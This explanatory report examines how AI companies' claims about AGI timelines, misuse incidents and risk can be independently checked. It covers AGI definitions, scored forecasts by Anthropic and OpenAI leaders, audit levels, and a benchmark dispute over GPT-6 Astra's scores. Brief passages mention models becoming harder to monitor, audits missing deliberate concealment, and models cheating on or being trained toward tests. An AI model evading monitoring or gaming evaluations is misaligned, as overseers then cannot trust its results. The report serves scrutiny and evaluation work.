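# Verifying AI companies' claims about AGI timelines, misuse incidents and biological risk

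## What AI companies claim and what it takes to check a claim

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They make many public statements about how capable their models are, how soon better ones will come, who has misused them and how dangerous they may be. Governments, investors and customers act on these statements. Independent verification means a check by someone the company does not control, using evidence the company did not select alone. It is hard to get because the test records, unreleased models and user logs are mostly kept on the companies' own computers.

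### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are forecasts. In 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", its term for something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in late 2026 or early 2027. AGI loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. To be checkable, a forecast like this must specify what will arrive and by when. Anthropic's web summary did so fairly well. Its formal submission, Anthropic (2025), was more tentative, saying that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If none has emerged by January 2028, the summary was wrong, but the submission arguably was not, because it said only that such systems could emerge by then. Nobody has decisive evidence when the forecast is made, although the company knows more than anyone else about its next model. An outsider can check the forecast by recording its exact wording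 and waiting for the date to pass.

A claim about what a model can do now should be easier to check than a forecast, since the model exists. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, talked to reporters about AGI. Reports differ on what he claimed. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that he said Astra qualifies as AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account from The New Stack in which Brockman called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and, when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, described AGI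 as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A test could refute only the first version. To support it, OpenAI would need a definition of AGI and measurements showing that Astra meets it. Anyone with an account can gather some of this evidence, because the model is on sale.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it labels GTG-1002 had misused its model Claude for espionage. Such a report is true only if the attack happened, the model did as much of the work as the company says, and the people the company names were behind it. The company has the account logs, and the victims, if they know they were attacked, have traces on their own machines. An outsider can look for the victims, or for the same attacker elsewhere, only if the company publishes enough technical detail to search with.

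Companies also make statements about risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reported that, as OpenAI launched Astra, its own researchers were warning that the most capable systems are becoming harder to monitor. Another example is a company's statement that its model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon. That statement is about uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Most of the harm that risk statements concern has not happened, so checking them depends on tests. The company holds the tests, and often the version of the model without safeguards that a worst-case test needs. It may also have a decent reason to withhold details, since a full account of how an attack would go is useful to an attacker. Outsiders can run their own trials with whatever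 models they can get, or ask the company for access.

### Definitions of AGI

Researchers do not agree on what AGI is, so a claim to have reached it, or to be two years away, has no fixed meaning until the speaker picks a definition. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic lists four properties for powerful AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, and it needed a definition precise enough to use in its questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets one out.

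| | OpenAI's Charter | Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it must beat or match | Humans, level not given | Nobel Prize winners | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Across what | Most economically valuable work | Most disciplines | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | Not excluded | Must control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections | Excluded |
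| Working alone | "Highly autonomous" | For hours, days or even weeks | Not stated |
| Cost of running it | No limit | No limit | At most five times the equivalent human labour |
| On the market | Not required | Not required | Required |

A system could prove theorems and design experiments like a Nobel laureate, run laboratory robots, work unattended for a week, and cost twenty times as much as the person it replaces. It would have Anthropic's four properties but fail the institute's test on cost alone. It would also fail if it were mediocre at insurance adjusting, because the institute's test covers every desk occupation. A cheap office system that beats nine in ten professionals at every desk job but produces no Nobel-level ideas would pass the institute's test and fail Anthropic's. Whether it satisfies the Charter depends on whether "most economically valuable work" includes nursing,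 building and cooking, which the Charter doesn't specify.

The same organisation can use two definitions at once. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own article describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile. The definition on the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics but not the ability to carry out long tasks, and 80,000 Hours point out in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that a model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

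The differences between the table's columns affect how forecast dates compare. The institute's median expert puts AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, while Anthropic's summary gave 2026 or 2027 for powerful AI. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and some from the differences between the columns, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

For some years, a claim of AGI also had financial consequences. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a test that lawyers could apply. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over time. According to documents that The Information reported in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its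 earliest investors, a test that has little to do with intelligence. In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technical progress. Willison and The Verge both interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause, which is consistent with Brockman's remark in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. If they are right, the expert panel, the only outside body with a duty to check an AGI claim from OpenAI, lost that duty about four months before OpenAI's president made such a claim.

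### Four grades of checking

The easiest check is to compare the claim with public facts. This needs no permission and can catch contradictions, changed wording and missed dates. Brockman also told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. The Next Web found that the framework for that review is voluntary and expressly disclaims any power to approve a model before release. The remark may well be accurate, but it carries less weight than it seemed to. Reading can also show that a company has offered no evidence for a claim. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI is now in most cases smarter than the best scientists, he offered no concrete evidence, as the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg noted in *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. This kind of check cannot confirm a figure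 that exists only inside the company. Public evidence can also be slow to check. OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical results from its systems, and Dir.bg reports complaints from mathematicians that they have become an unpaid checking service for proofs that may take years to work through.

The next level of checking is for an outsider to repeat a company's test on the public model. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, against 78.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with an account could try to run the test again. A matching score would confirm the reported number, but not that the test measures what the company says it measures or that the questions had stayed out of the training data. A lower score would be hard to interpret, because the public product includes more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler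 and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change behaviour while the model stays the same: hidden instructions, filters, tools, memory, and rules that send some requests to a different model. A filter might, for example, refuse the test's requests. Testing the public product also provides no information about models that the company uses only in-house. Even so, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

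Testing with special access removes some of these obstacles. The developer lets a third-party evaluator, such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, try several versions of a model, read its intermediate reasoning and turn off its safety filters. This is roughly the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. They estimate that it takes a few weeks to a few months and costs, very loosely, $300,000 to $600,000. It can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have used it to find safety problems that developers fixed before release. It can miss abilities that take unusual skill to draw out. Because the evaluators take most of what the company tells them at face value, it cannot detect deliberate concealment or a system the company never mentioned. A typical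 finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks, which a headline might overstate as "the model cannot help with cyberattacks". The developer can also influence when the test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

Inspecting internal records is the deepest grade of checking, and some claims can't be checked any other way. The evidence for how much of a company's research its AI already does, or what a suspended account typed during an attack, is in the company's logs. At the second level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors spend months examining test logs, decision records and accounts of how the company used its computing power, and interviewing staff, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more. They also rerun a sample of the company's own tests. With this access, they can see whether the company picked its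 favourable results and whether it followed its own release procedure. They can still miss problems outside their sample, an undisclosed training run, or a careful fraud. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a period, are a recent attempt at this kind of access. The third level would add years of continuous monitoring, and the fourth would also add unannounced inspections and physical tests of the chips. Brundage and colleagues call the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

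An honest audit can still mislead if people apply its findings to models it didn't cover. A company runs many models at once, and auditors may be right about the flagship while a riskier internal version goes unchecked. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for more auditing, and its recommendation warrants some caution because several of the people who wrote it work for organisations that carry out such audits or want to, including METR and Apollo Research. But the paper also spells out what each level of audit would miss, which suggests it isn't just promoting their services.

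### Incentives, and what they prove

AI companies have financial reasons to make large claims. Predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy, as Barfield (2025) observed in *Startups and academics clash*. A company also gets a better price for its shares if buyers expect it to own the most important technology in history. Companies make similar claims when selling to customers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, called Astra the "world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post about the company's routes to customers. At an Amazon Web Services conference, Altman said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported the remark alongside an offer of up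 to $25 million in credits for Amazon customers who use an OpenAI cybersecurity model.

Warnings can also benefit the companies that issue them. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies present the technology as so dangerous that only they can be trusted to run it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. Regulation gives companies another reason to warn of a danger, since the first to describe it has a good chance of shaping the rule. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposed in a November 2026 essay that progress past set capability thresholds should require proof of adequate safeguards. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising yardstick.

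Companies have the opposite incentive with misuse incidents, which is to stay silent. A company that admits its model took part in a break-in gives plaintiffs and regulators material to use against it and gives customers a reason to leave. Brundage and colleagues note that safety teams can also face internal pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An unreported incident is harder to detect than an exaggerated claim because there is no statement to check.

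A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that a claim is false or insincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies pursuing them. Such selection would produce confident executives and sceptical professors without anyone lying, so the disagreement between industry and universities is weak evidence about which side is correct.

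Companies have also reported facts that hurt them. The warning from OpenAI's researchers about monitoring came out alongside the company's most important product of the year. In its November essay, as The Free Press Journal reported, OpenAI said that in September it had stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to work on safety and security, and that the pause had hurt it against its rivals. An admission like that deserves more credit than a boast, but it also helps OpenAI's case, because OpenAI also uses the essay to argue for shared standards that would put rivals under the same restraint. Outsiders cannot tell from the public product how long the pause lasted or which models it covered. To check, they would need the training logs, which OpenAI holds.

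## Dated forecasts by company leaders and how they turned out

Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have made several dated forecasts. Some of the dates have passed, and the rest will pass within about two years. The exact wording matters because people who repeat a forecast tend to drop its hedges, and the companies have sometimes done this themselves.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What could settle it | Result so far |
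|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | March 2025 | September 2025 | AI's share of the lines that programmers keep | Missed across the industry and probably at Anthropic, though Amodei said it had come true there |
| "Powerful AI" (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Early 2027, or end of 2027 in the softer version | Tests of four listed properties | Not yet due |
| Automated research intern (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Success rate on research tasks that take days | OpenAI says it met the goal |
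| Automated AI researcher (Altman) | October 2025 | March 2028 | Unclear without a fuller definition | Not yet due |
| AI that trains its own successor (Jack Clark, Anthropic) | May 2026 | End of 2027 (30%), end of 2028 (about 60%) | A frontier training run that no person takes part in | Not yet due |

### AI writing 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). The first forecast was due by 10 September 2025. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether scripts that are run once and deleted count.

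If he meant everyone's code, he was wrong. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to tell human code from machine code and applied it to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Their human examples were Python functions from 2018, before capable generative models existed. To create the machine examples, one language model described human code in English and another wrote a new function from the description. AI-assisted coding in the United States rose from around 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. That share would have had to triple in about nine months to reach 90% on time.

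AI was almost certainly not writing 90% of code in September 2025. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, asked developers at more than 400 companies how much of their code AI writes. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports an average of 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% in the first. These are developers' own estimates, and DX treats them as the share of work that people hand to AI, not as a count of lines. Some developers may overstate their use because they think it reflects well on them, but they would have to understate it hugely for the true figure to have been 90% the previous September.

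Other published measures are less useful. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 code repositories behind widely used open-source packages. Explicit markers of AI authorship appeared on 5.32% of changes in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. These figures are minimums, since programmers can use AI without leaving a marker. The Information published a grade of F for the forecast after six months, but this is weak evidence because the grade came from Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot.

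The forecast was more accurate inside Anthropic. In autumn 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said "on many teams" and "not uniformly". About seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that AI wrote something like 50% of merged code, meaning code that programmers had accepted into a shared codebase, with a minority of teams at about 90%. Counting every useful throwaway script would bring the company's figure closer to 90%, but few people would interpret the forecast that way. Redwood's estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't fully check it either.

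By January 2026 the claims had grown. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, wrote on X that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Amodei wrote only that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about AI risk published the same month. His claim is compatible with Cherny's but weaker, and it appears in the more careful document.

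When the twelve months were up, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged the forecast fairly kindly, saying that Amodei wasn't exactly right but that AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code. The technology blog's better point is that much of this code would not have existed without AI. Suppose a team that writes 1,000 lines a week by hand also starts using AI to generate 9,000 lines a week of small tools it would not otherwise have built. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, although the programmers still write as much as before.

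Amodei predicted the direction correctly but got the date wrong, though at his own company he may have been off by only months. His twelve-month remark can't be judged wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI became firmer as the company repeated it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that such systems could come as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. In March 2025 Anthropic cited the essay on its website but left out that caveat, though its formal submission to the White House had included it.

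Four days after the date on that submission, Amodei gave another version at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said, with 70 or 80% confidence, that he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years", which means by March 2029 at the latest. Someone who is 75% sure of arrival by 2029 could easily think it unlikely by early 2027.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out". He presented this as what he had said in 2024, but "one to two years" now runs to January 2028, later than it did when he first wrote the essay. Fortune (2026) then paraphrased him as saying that AI as capable as all humans *will* arrive within two years, so scoring that sentence would test Fortune's wording rather than his.

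The predicted capability also differs between documents. The 2025 submission describes abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel laureates. Amodei's essays define the system as smarter than a laureate in most relevant fields, and add that the computers used to train it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A slow model that only equalled the laureates would meet the submission's definition but not the essays'. Neither definition includes a test or specifies who would decide whether a system meets it.

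Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has estimated that "broadly superhuman AI" is about 1.3 years away, at the end of 2027, which implies he was speaking around September 2026. This was his personal estimate and not the company's position, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. Broadly superhuman AI is close to, but not quite the same as, powerful AI, and his date is later than the one on Anthropic's website.

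In 2025, Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would admit a missed forecast late or not at all, rather than revising it during 2026. The January essay did give a less definite date, but with no mention that the forecast had changed. Amodei has also judged his own record generously. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin may be fair for a long trend, but applied to the forecast for powerful AI, it would allow for an arrival in 2028 or even early 2029.

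### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, according to its own measurements.

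OpenAI's announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finishes only one such task in ten would arguably satisfy it. It also sets no limit on how much human direction the system can receive.

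Much of the evidence is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents running in parallel for two hours count as one, whether or not they produce anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI points out that its computing supply had also grown.

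The most relevant evidence is how often the agents succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks assigned by its researchers had succeeded, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention.

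Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers gave the agents 100 such tasks and the agents completed 60. People would have stepped in on more than 30 of those 60, so the agents would have completed fewer than 30 of the 100 alone. The text of the post gives no actual success rate, and it doesn't distinguish between a one-line correction and rescuing a failing attempt. A 4 to 8 hour task is also at most one working day, while the definition refers to a few days. OpenAI's charts break success down by task length, but the text gives no figure for those longer tasks.

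The claim could still be true, since human interns also need help and OpenAI's wording allows for it. A system that can do some multi-day research tasks with supervision would be a real advance on what the company had a year earlier.

But Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and announced the result. An announcement is good evidence of success only if the company would probably have stayed silent after a failure. Suppose OpenAI was certain to make the announcement if its system met a strict standard, and 60% likely to make it if the system fell a little short. Someone who had thought the two outcomes equally likely should then put the chance that the system met the standard at only about 63%. The 60% is a guess, but a high figure is reasonable because OpenAI's definition had no pass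 mark. OpenAI also had a public deadline to meet and a reason to look ahead of its rivals.

The company's admissions make the details more believable than the headline. It chose to publish the intervention figure, calls its measurements preliminary, and says that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI now describes its March 2028 goal as an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision, but doesn't specify how much supervision is allowed. The goal would be much easier to check if OpenAI published a pass mark now, such as completing 70% of week-long research tasks without help, and let an outside group pick the tasks at random from OpenAI's logs and grade the results.

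### How to score a forecast

The usual way to score a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability and *o* is the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever the outcome.

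Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given forecasts that suit this method. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave a probability of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028. He would say 30% if pressed for a figure for 2027. The 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if this happens by the end of 2027 and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The two forecasts together have three possible outcomes: it happens by the end of 2027, it happens during 2028, or it doesn't happen by the end of 2028.

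| When it happens | Score for 30% by end of 2027 | Score for 60% by end of 2028 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
| During 2028 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Later or never | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.225 |

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest expected score, which is the best one, by reporting the probability they believe. If Clark believes 30% and reports 30%, he should expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If he reports 10% to seem cautious, or 50% to seem bold, his expected score rises to 0.25. One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, though, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. A record becomes informative after dozens of questions, and company leaders have made far fewer scorable forecasts than that.

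Most of the forecasts above can't be scored this way because they lack a probability. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" gets a good score of 0.04 if it meant 20%, but a poor score of 0.64 if it meant 80%. Readers can't tell which probability to use, and the forecaster can choose one afterwards. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation. Clark's 30% covers nearly the same event and period but sounds much less imminent.

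Redwood Research avoided this problem for the code forecast by inferring a probability. If Amodei's best guess was about four and a half months, the middle of his range, he was perhaps 65% confident that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. If the forecast failed, as Redwood believes, its Brier score is 0.65² ≈ 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But the 65% is Redwood's estimate, and Amodei could reasonably object to it.

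A forecast without a date can never fail, because a phrase like "considerably further out" can apply to any future year.

Even careful forecasters can define an event inconsistently. At the start of his essay, Clark describes a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, but near the end he describes a frontier model that is able to train one. If a company has a model in 2028 that most experts think could do this, but nobody lets it try, the forecast will have come true under the first wording, while people could still dispute it under the second.

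### Forecasters outside the companies

Outside forecasters have less to gain from predicting an early date, but their forecasts can be just as hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. A median gives a 50% probability that the event happens by that date, so on its own it gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Judging the experts' accuracy before 2050 requires their probabilities for earlier years, or their forecasts of nearer events such as benchmark scores. Metaculus publishes the conditions that would settle its AGI question, which makes its forecasts easier to score. But its definition is loose enough that a good score wouldn't show that someone had predicted the change most people care about.

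Outsiders who follow the field closely also hedge their forecasts. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks it isn't unreasonable to expect AI systems to do roughly 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026. METR measures the length of task AI can complete, and Clark gives its figure for early 2026 as about 12 hours. As Clark reports it, Cotra's forecast has a date and a unit of measurement but no probability.

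Sceptics have also made mistakes. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues predicted that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code, and that others insisted this couldn't happen. This is his own recollection and he named no critics, but the predictions he described came true. Fortune overstated his latest forecast in its article on his January essay, but judged that he had been largely accurate about when certain AI abilities would arrive and less so about their effects on the world. The code forecast fits that pattern only loosely, because it concerned both what models can do and how quickly programmers would adopt them.

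Redwood Research has the clearest outside record on any of these cases. Its analyst expected the 90% forecast to miss its deadline, and on the evidence above it did. He then estimated that Anthropic would need 9 to 15 months from the original prediction, or until sometime between December 2025 and June 2026. Cherny made his "pretty much 100%" claim within that period, but he made it on social media, and Redwood had already advised against trusting offhand figures from Anthropic on this subject.

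The same analyst's median date for the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032, though he thought it plausible before 2029. Clark gave a 60% chance by the end of 2028 to a closely related and arguably harder event, since training a successor may take research ideas as well as engineering. Clark wrote about seven months later, with evidence from newer models. Even so, their forecasts for nearly the same thing differ by several years, and what happens by the end of 2028 should help show which was closer.

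## Test scores used as evidence that general AI is near

People who expect AGI soon often cite scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. But two of the best-known results of 2026 changed enormously without any change to the model. One changed when the testers used different software around the model, and the other when they changed how they counted runs in which the model cheated.

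### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests to measure the gap between current AI and AGI. Players get no instructions. They must work out the rules and the goal by trying things and watching what changes on the screen, then plan how to reach the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. Every frontier model that ARC Prize tested when the benchmark launched in March 2026 scored below 1%.

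The scoring rule rewards efficiency as well as solving games, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of them. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for that level and a model that needs 100 gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns no bonus, later levels count for more, and thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

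The scores also depend on which human player sets the standard. In March, The Decoder described the standard as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median player among those who completed the level, which is easier to match. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, well short of 100%.

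ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games as demonstrations and bases its official scores on unpublished ones, in which a model has to discover the rules as it plays. If a game were public, players would post solutions, and a model trained on those posts could replay the winning moves. The official set, which ARC Prize calls "Semi-Private", isn't fully secret because testing a commercial model over the internet means sending each screen to the developer's servers.

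Keeping test games private also doesn't stop a company from training on similar ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on the older Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. OpenAI's Astra came out later still, so OpenAI had even more time to train for the format, but it may not have done so.

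### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize ran Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model keep whatever notes it writes. According to OpenAI's July account, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If a model worked out at move 30 that a red switch opens a distant door, that reasoning would be gone by move 31, and the model would have to work it out again unless it had put the discovery in its notes.

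The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, it also replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
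|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects Astra's score. At its lowest setting with the adapter, Astra scores 34 points higher than at its highest setting on the Standard harness. This suggests that Astra did worse on the Standard harness mostly because it lost memory, not because it reasoned poorly about individual moves. The Provider Adapter run also cost less at maximum effort, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the Standard run.

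ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that scores are comparable, since a difference in score under identical conditions should reflect a difference between models. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. And it has reason to distrust harnesses that give a model more help. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game, presumably because the harness builders had done much of the reasoning for the known one.

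OpenAI objects that the Standard harness handicaps its models in a way that its own products do not. It trains its models to retain their reasoning during a long task, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both allow this. In July, OpenAI ran Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. Turning on the two memory settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced its output to about a sixth. Unlike the Duke harness, neither setting contains any information about the games.

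François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted that distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general-purpose settings that any paying developer can use. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less even, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both harnesses.

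The Provider Adapter score shows what a developer can get out of Astra today, but measuring how much better Astra is than other models requires matching conditions. OpenAI's presentation of that comparison was misleading. A table in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol as the like-for-like comparison, and notes that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched one.

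In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI told evaluators who compare systems to use the same harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance. It also asked them to label any comparison between systems with different setups.

Astra is a large improvement on Sol with either harness. On the Standard harness, its score is eight times Sol's. On the more generous one, the closest comparison is 99.9% for Astra against 38.3% for Sol, although Sol's figure comes from OpenAI's own test on the public games. But other models may also be able to clear the games with the right software. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

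### A saturated test and AGI

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that its score is too close to the maximum for the test to be useful in comparing it with better models. This is true on the Provider Adapter harness but not on the Standard one, where Astra is 37 points short. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, and it acknowledged that they had not.

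The two organisations' statements are compatible. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model that can't learn simple games fails that definition, so a low score is strong evidence against AGI. A high score is much weaker evidence for it, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and many human skills, such as settling a family dispute, have neither. ARC Prize said at the test's launch, when every model scored below 1%, that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra scored well.

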